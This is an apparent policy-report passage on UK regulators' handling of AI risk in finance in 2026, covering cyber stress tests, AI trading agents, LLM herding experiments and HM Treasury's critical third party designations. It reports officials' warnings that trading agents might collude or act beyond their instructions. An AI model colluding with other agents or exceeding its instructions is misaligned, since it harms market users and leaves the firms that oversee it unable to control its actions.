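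Firms had reason to take part, since 88% of respondents to a survey by the Bank and the FCA expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The regulators also opened a consultation, running until 26 February 2027, on how firms should manage cyber risk. The proposed guidance explains existing requirements and adds no new rules, so the Bank kept to the approach it defended in April, although it changed what it tests.

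The timetable is the weak point of the 2027 test. If the test takes as long as the current one, its findings will come out around the middle of 2028. By Bailey's estimate of how long a model stays at the frontier, several generations of models could appear between the writing of the scenario and the publication of its lessons. A scenario built around one model's skills would therefore become outdated quickly. The delay matters less if the scenario concentrates on recovery, because a bank needs to rebuild its records and reconnect to payment systems whichever model the attacker used.

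### AI trading

Officials' warnings about AI trading grew stronger during the year, though they saw little of it in practice. In the Portugal speech, Breeden said that trading agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all reacted to a signal in the same way (The Next Web, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). In November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a warning from Jonathan Hall of the FPC that agents might also collude and threaten liquidity, the ability of other traders to buy and sell without moving prices much.

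Yet Bailey had told the committee in July that agentic trading was "still more talk than actuality". He thought banks would first have to settle who was liable when an agent went beyond its instructions, since an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be held responsible. In November, the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), and only 2% of firms in the Bank and FCA's latest survey reported agents with broad autonomy.

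Because there is so little real trading to observe, researchers have turned to experiments. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee put large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) through laboratory tests that psychologists and economists had designed for people. A trader in such a test receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then chooses how to trade. Herding means ignoring the hint and following the others.

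The economists ran four sessions of eight AI traders for each version of the test. In one version, the price always reflects what earlier trades revealed, so following the crowd brings no advantage. In another, the price-setter does not know whether there has been any news. The informed traders know that an earlier trade had a 95% chance of coming from another informed trader. The price-setter puts that chance at only about 14% (95% of 15%), because there was only a 15% chance of any news. The price therefore moves too little, and a trader can sometimes profit by following the crowd against its own hint.

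The AI traders herded less than people had in similar experiments. This is encouraging if the worry is panic, because a trader that sticks to its own information can help stop a crowd from forming. But the FPC's main worry is that funds using the same model will sell together without watching one another, which would not count as herding as the experiments define it.

The design could not test for that because each of the 32 AI traders represented the average response of the same four models, two from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Amazon. Averaging smooths out the differences between models that a regulator would want to measure. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The test gave each trader a separate hint, whereas real funds often buy the same data.

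The Bank of England's own project comes closer to the problem. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on 4 June. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the partners will build a simulated market in which LLM agents manage portfolios, and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to know how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. The project's poster, BIS's *Project Logos*, also lists amplification under stress and ways of changing the agents' behaviour.

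One such change, suggested in Breeden's April letter, is to build public policy objectives into agents' goals. An agent designed only to limit its own losses will try to sell before everyone else. If its goal also takes into account the effect of its sales on the market, it may sell more slowly. But a fund whose agent sells slowly may lose money to one whose agent sells faster, so a firm would have little reason to adopt the change unless others did too.

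The project was still under way in late November and had published no results. Even good results would describe simulated portfolio managers, and the Bank would still need to find out how closely they resemble the systems firms use. A SWES could help, since the Bank can use it to ask firms which models they rely on and how much they would sell. But firms may not know how their agents would behave in a crisis, so the Bank could run the agents in a simulated market instead of relying on the firms' expectations.

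One of Bloomberg's sources said in October that AI-related turmoil was among the options for the next SWES. Another said that the Bank had made no decision, and a third said that it had other options. "Turmoil" could also mean another fall in AI share prices, so choosing that option would not guarantee a test of AI trading. If the Bank waits for the private-markets exercise to finish in 2027 and then takes as long as it did over the first SWES, it will not have results before the middle of 2028.

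## The designation of critical third parties in 2026

While the Bank planned its tests, HM Treasury still had to decide which suppliers to bring under the critical third parties (CTP) regime. *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reports that the Treasury rejected the "wait and see" label in the April reply to the Treasury Committee. The Treasury said it was gathering evidence and expected to make its initial designation decisions in 2026. This timetable matched the committee's deadline, but the initial decisions could fall short of the scope it wanted by leaving out some of the major providers.

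Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* quoted Hillier, the committee's chair, as saying that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". She said the regime's powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable".

She had a point, since the rules had been in force for more than 15 months and HM Treasury's guidance allows about six months for a designation. But less than three months after the reply, HM Treasury announced its first four designations. If it followed its usual process, it began work around January, when the committee published its report. The committee may have led it to act sooner, or it may have been keeping to the forecast that Lucy Rigby, then the minister responsible, had made in November.

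### Four cloud companies

On 10 July 2026, HM Treasury designated Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited as critical third parties, with effect from 13 July. The government's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), gave the reason that disruption at one large cloud supplier could affect many financial firms at once, and did not mention AI.

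Rachel Blake, who had replaced Rigby as Economic Secretary to the Treasury, wrote to the committee the same day. According to Beyond the Vote's summary of her letter, *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), she called the designations the start of a rolling programme but expected the regime to cover only a small number of suppliers.

All four companies publicly supported the regime. Google was a little more guarded, saying that the regime could improve resilience "with effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement". The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle 'critical'* (2026) suggested that companies hoping to sell more to banks would value designation, though Blake's letter warned against reading it as a mark of quality.

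The Next Web also reported that HM Treasury had found that more than 65% of UK organisations rely on the same four providers, a figure that does not appear in the government's press release. The figure is a poor guide to the danger in finance. It covers organisations in general, so it does not show how many banks or insurers use the four providers. It also combines the four, but the damage from an outage would depend on how many firms relied on the provider that failed and what they used it for.

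Hillier welcomed the designations. Simmonds (2026) reported in *Government announces first critical third party designations* that the committee would now focus on how the regulators implement the regime.

### Five more suppliers

On 17 November, HM Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The total was still nine in early December. The five firms supply specialised services that many financial firms share, and none is mainly a cloud company or an AI developer.

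BlackRock, best known as an asset manager, also sells Aladdin, a platform other investors use to track their holdings, measure risk and manage trades. If Aladdin failed on a day of falling prices, many large investors would lose track of their positions at the same time. Bloomberg supplies prices, news and trading tools. Without them, dealers would find it harder to value bonds, and some would probably stop quoting prices until they could do so.

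Broadridge's software processes trades after the buyer and seller have agreed them. A long failure of that software could leave cash and securities stuck between firms, much like the attack in the Bank's 2024 cyber stress test. Bottomline and Form3 connect banks and businesses to payment systems, so a fault at either could stop payments at several institutions whose own computers were working. Form3 says it runs its services on several clouds at once, which should help it survive the loss of one.

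Aladdin is also relevant to the committee's worry about herding, because if many investors measure risk with the same software, they may all decide to sell on the same day. Designation would do little about this, because the regulators oversee the resilience of a supplier's service. BlackRock must show that it can keep Aladdin running, but the regime is not designed to make Aladdin's users behave differently from one another. Designation would also do little about an AI model that worked perfectly but led all its users to make the same trade.

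### How far firms depend on outside AI

The Bank and the FCA published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire, and 86% of respondents used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. The regulators cautioned that changes in the respondents and the scope of the questions limit direct comparison.

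Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms rated highly material, meaning the most important to their business, the share rose from 35% to 53%. This is the survey's strongest evidence for the committee's concern, since it suggests that firms now depend on outside suppliers for more than half of their most important AI.

The 53% covers only highly material systems, which made up about 7% of all reported systems, down from 16% in 2024, as Wraight (2026) explains in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Systems that were both highly material and externally supplied therefore fell from between 5% and 6% of the total to a little under 4%. But firms reported many more systems overall, including more highly material ones. Even if the number of highly material systems had stayed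 level, the rise in the externally supplied share from 35% to 53% would have increased the number from outside suppliers by about half, so the actual increase among respondents was larger.

Ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems, while almost half of respondents reported ten systems or fewer. These percentages therefore describe the AI systems at the heaviest users better than those at a typical firm. This may not matter much for financial stability if the heaviest users are also the largest banks.

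The top three cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported, compared with 73% for the top three cloud providers in the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The cloud market has probably become more concentrated, though the newer category also includes computing power. Counting relationships may also give a bank's small trial account as much weight as the cloud contract that runs its payments.

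Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Many firms evidently use more than one supplier, which could help them through an outage, but only if they can move the same task from one model to another.

### Are AI developers covered?

The committee had asked HM Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers. Of the six companies the committee wrote to during its inquiry, Amazon, Google and Microsoft now have designated subsidiaries, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI do not. HM Treasury met the recommendation on cloud providers more than five months early, but whether it met the recommendation on AI providers depends on what the three companies' designations cover.

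Banks can buy access to AI models directly from developers or through these clouds. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, for example, and Amazon to Anthropic's. The full CTP rules cover those models only if they are systemic services or affect the resilience of one. HM Treasury named the companies in its announcements but did not list their systemic services, so outsiders cannot tell whether these include any AI models.

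Suppose a bank uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud to screen payments for fraud. If the servers fail, the regulators can probably treat the problem as part of the cloud service they already oversee. If OpenAI withdraws the model because of a security flaw while the servers are still working, Microsoft would come under the full rules for the loss of the model only if the model passed that test. If the bank had bought the model directly from OpenAI, the regulators would have no powers over OpenAI under the CTP regime.

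The regulators can get some information about AI sold through cloud providers, because a critical third party's duty to deal openly with them extends beyond its systemic services. They could ask Microsoft, for example, which banks use which models and for what. They have no equivalent right to an answer from OpenAI or Anthropic under this regime.

The best argument for designating AI developers directly is that their customers know too little to protect themselves. In the 2026 survey, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built, and 81% relied on supplier assurances and contracts. A bank cannot inspect how a developer trains a model or tests an update, but regulators with powers over the developer could ask about both. The Cambridge report called reliance on OpenAI a "notable critical third-party risk consideration", according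 to Devdiscourse's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*.

However, a widely used model is not necessarily critical. The legal test concerns harm to the whole financial system, and most firms could manage for a day without an assistant that drafts emails or writes code, the most common kinds of agent in the 2026 survey. No more than 9% of respondents used agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades or starting payments, or planned to within a year. The regime's duties also suit cloud outages better than bad answers from a model. And replacing a model may be easier than moving a bank's databases to another cloud, although the bank would have to test the new model before using it for anything important.

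The evidence from 2026 gave HM Treasury a reasonable case for designating cloud providers first, but a weaker one for waiting until AI developers are plainly systemic. The law requires only that a failure could cause serious harm, and Bailey's estimate of the pace of AI implies that the leading model could change two or three times during a designation. Firms also expect their exposure to grow quickly. In the survey, 40% rated critical dependence on third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years. HM Treasury could gather evidence on a developer now without committing to designate it.

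A separate debate is whether the UK should regulate AI models regardless of who uses them. Sheldon Mills of the FCA said in July that the country should review the question because chatbots were influencing people's decisions about money (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). Mills was mainly concerned about consumers, and new rules on financial advice could still leave a developer with no duty to keep its service running for banks.

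### Outages and concentration

If Amazon had been a critical third party during its October 2025 outage, it would have had to test its services beforehand and report on the incident. Those duties might have shortened the disruption and left banks with less guesswork, but they could not have guaranteed that Amazon's staff would never misconfigure a system.

Oversight does not itself reduce concentration. The regime sets no limit on how many banks may use one supplier and does not require any bank to use two. If better testing halves the number of outages at a company that serves 60 banks, each remaining outage can still affect all 60. Designation might even increase concentration if cautious banks choose a company because it is designated. The regulators tried to prevent this by stating in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*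 (2026) that designation is not the same as authorisation.

Regulators could also use what they learn from suppliers to press banks that rely on the same supplier to improve their fallback plans. But spreading services over several clouds is expensive and gives staff more systems to secure and maintain, so it does not always make a bank safer.

The European Union acted earlier and designated more companies. In November 2025, its supervisors designated 19 technology suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector* listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Bloomberg, IBM and the telecoms company Orange among them. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the 19 either.

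The larger number does not prove that the EU's system is stricter, but its selection method has one clear advantage. European financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, which supervisors used to work out which suppliers mattered and how easily firms could replace them. A similar register could show the authorities when a model developer was becoming hard to replace, so they would not have to wait for the next survey.

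Both systems face the problem that the largest suppliers are American. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would gain over cloud companies by designating their European subsidiaries. The UK's July designations raise the same question. The Amazon fault of 2025 began in Virginia, and engineers at Amazon's American parent might have to carry out a British order to its European subsidiary. In November, however, HM Treasury went beyond local subsidiaries and designated two American entities, BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P.

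UK and EU supervisors agreed on 12 January 2026 to cooperate in overseeing these companies, according to Mondaq's *EU/UK financial regulators collaborate on oversight of critical ICT third party providers* (2026). Cooperation should spare suppliers some duplicated work, and it could help during an outage, when UK and EU regulators would both be asking the same supplier when service will resume.
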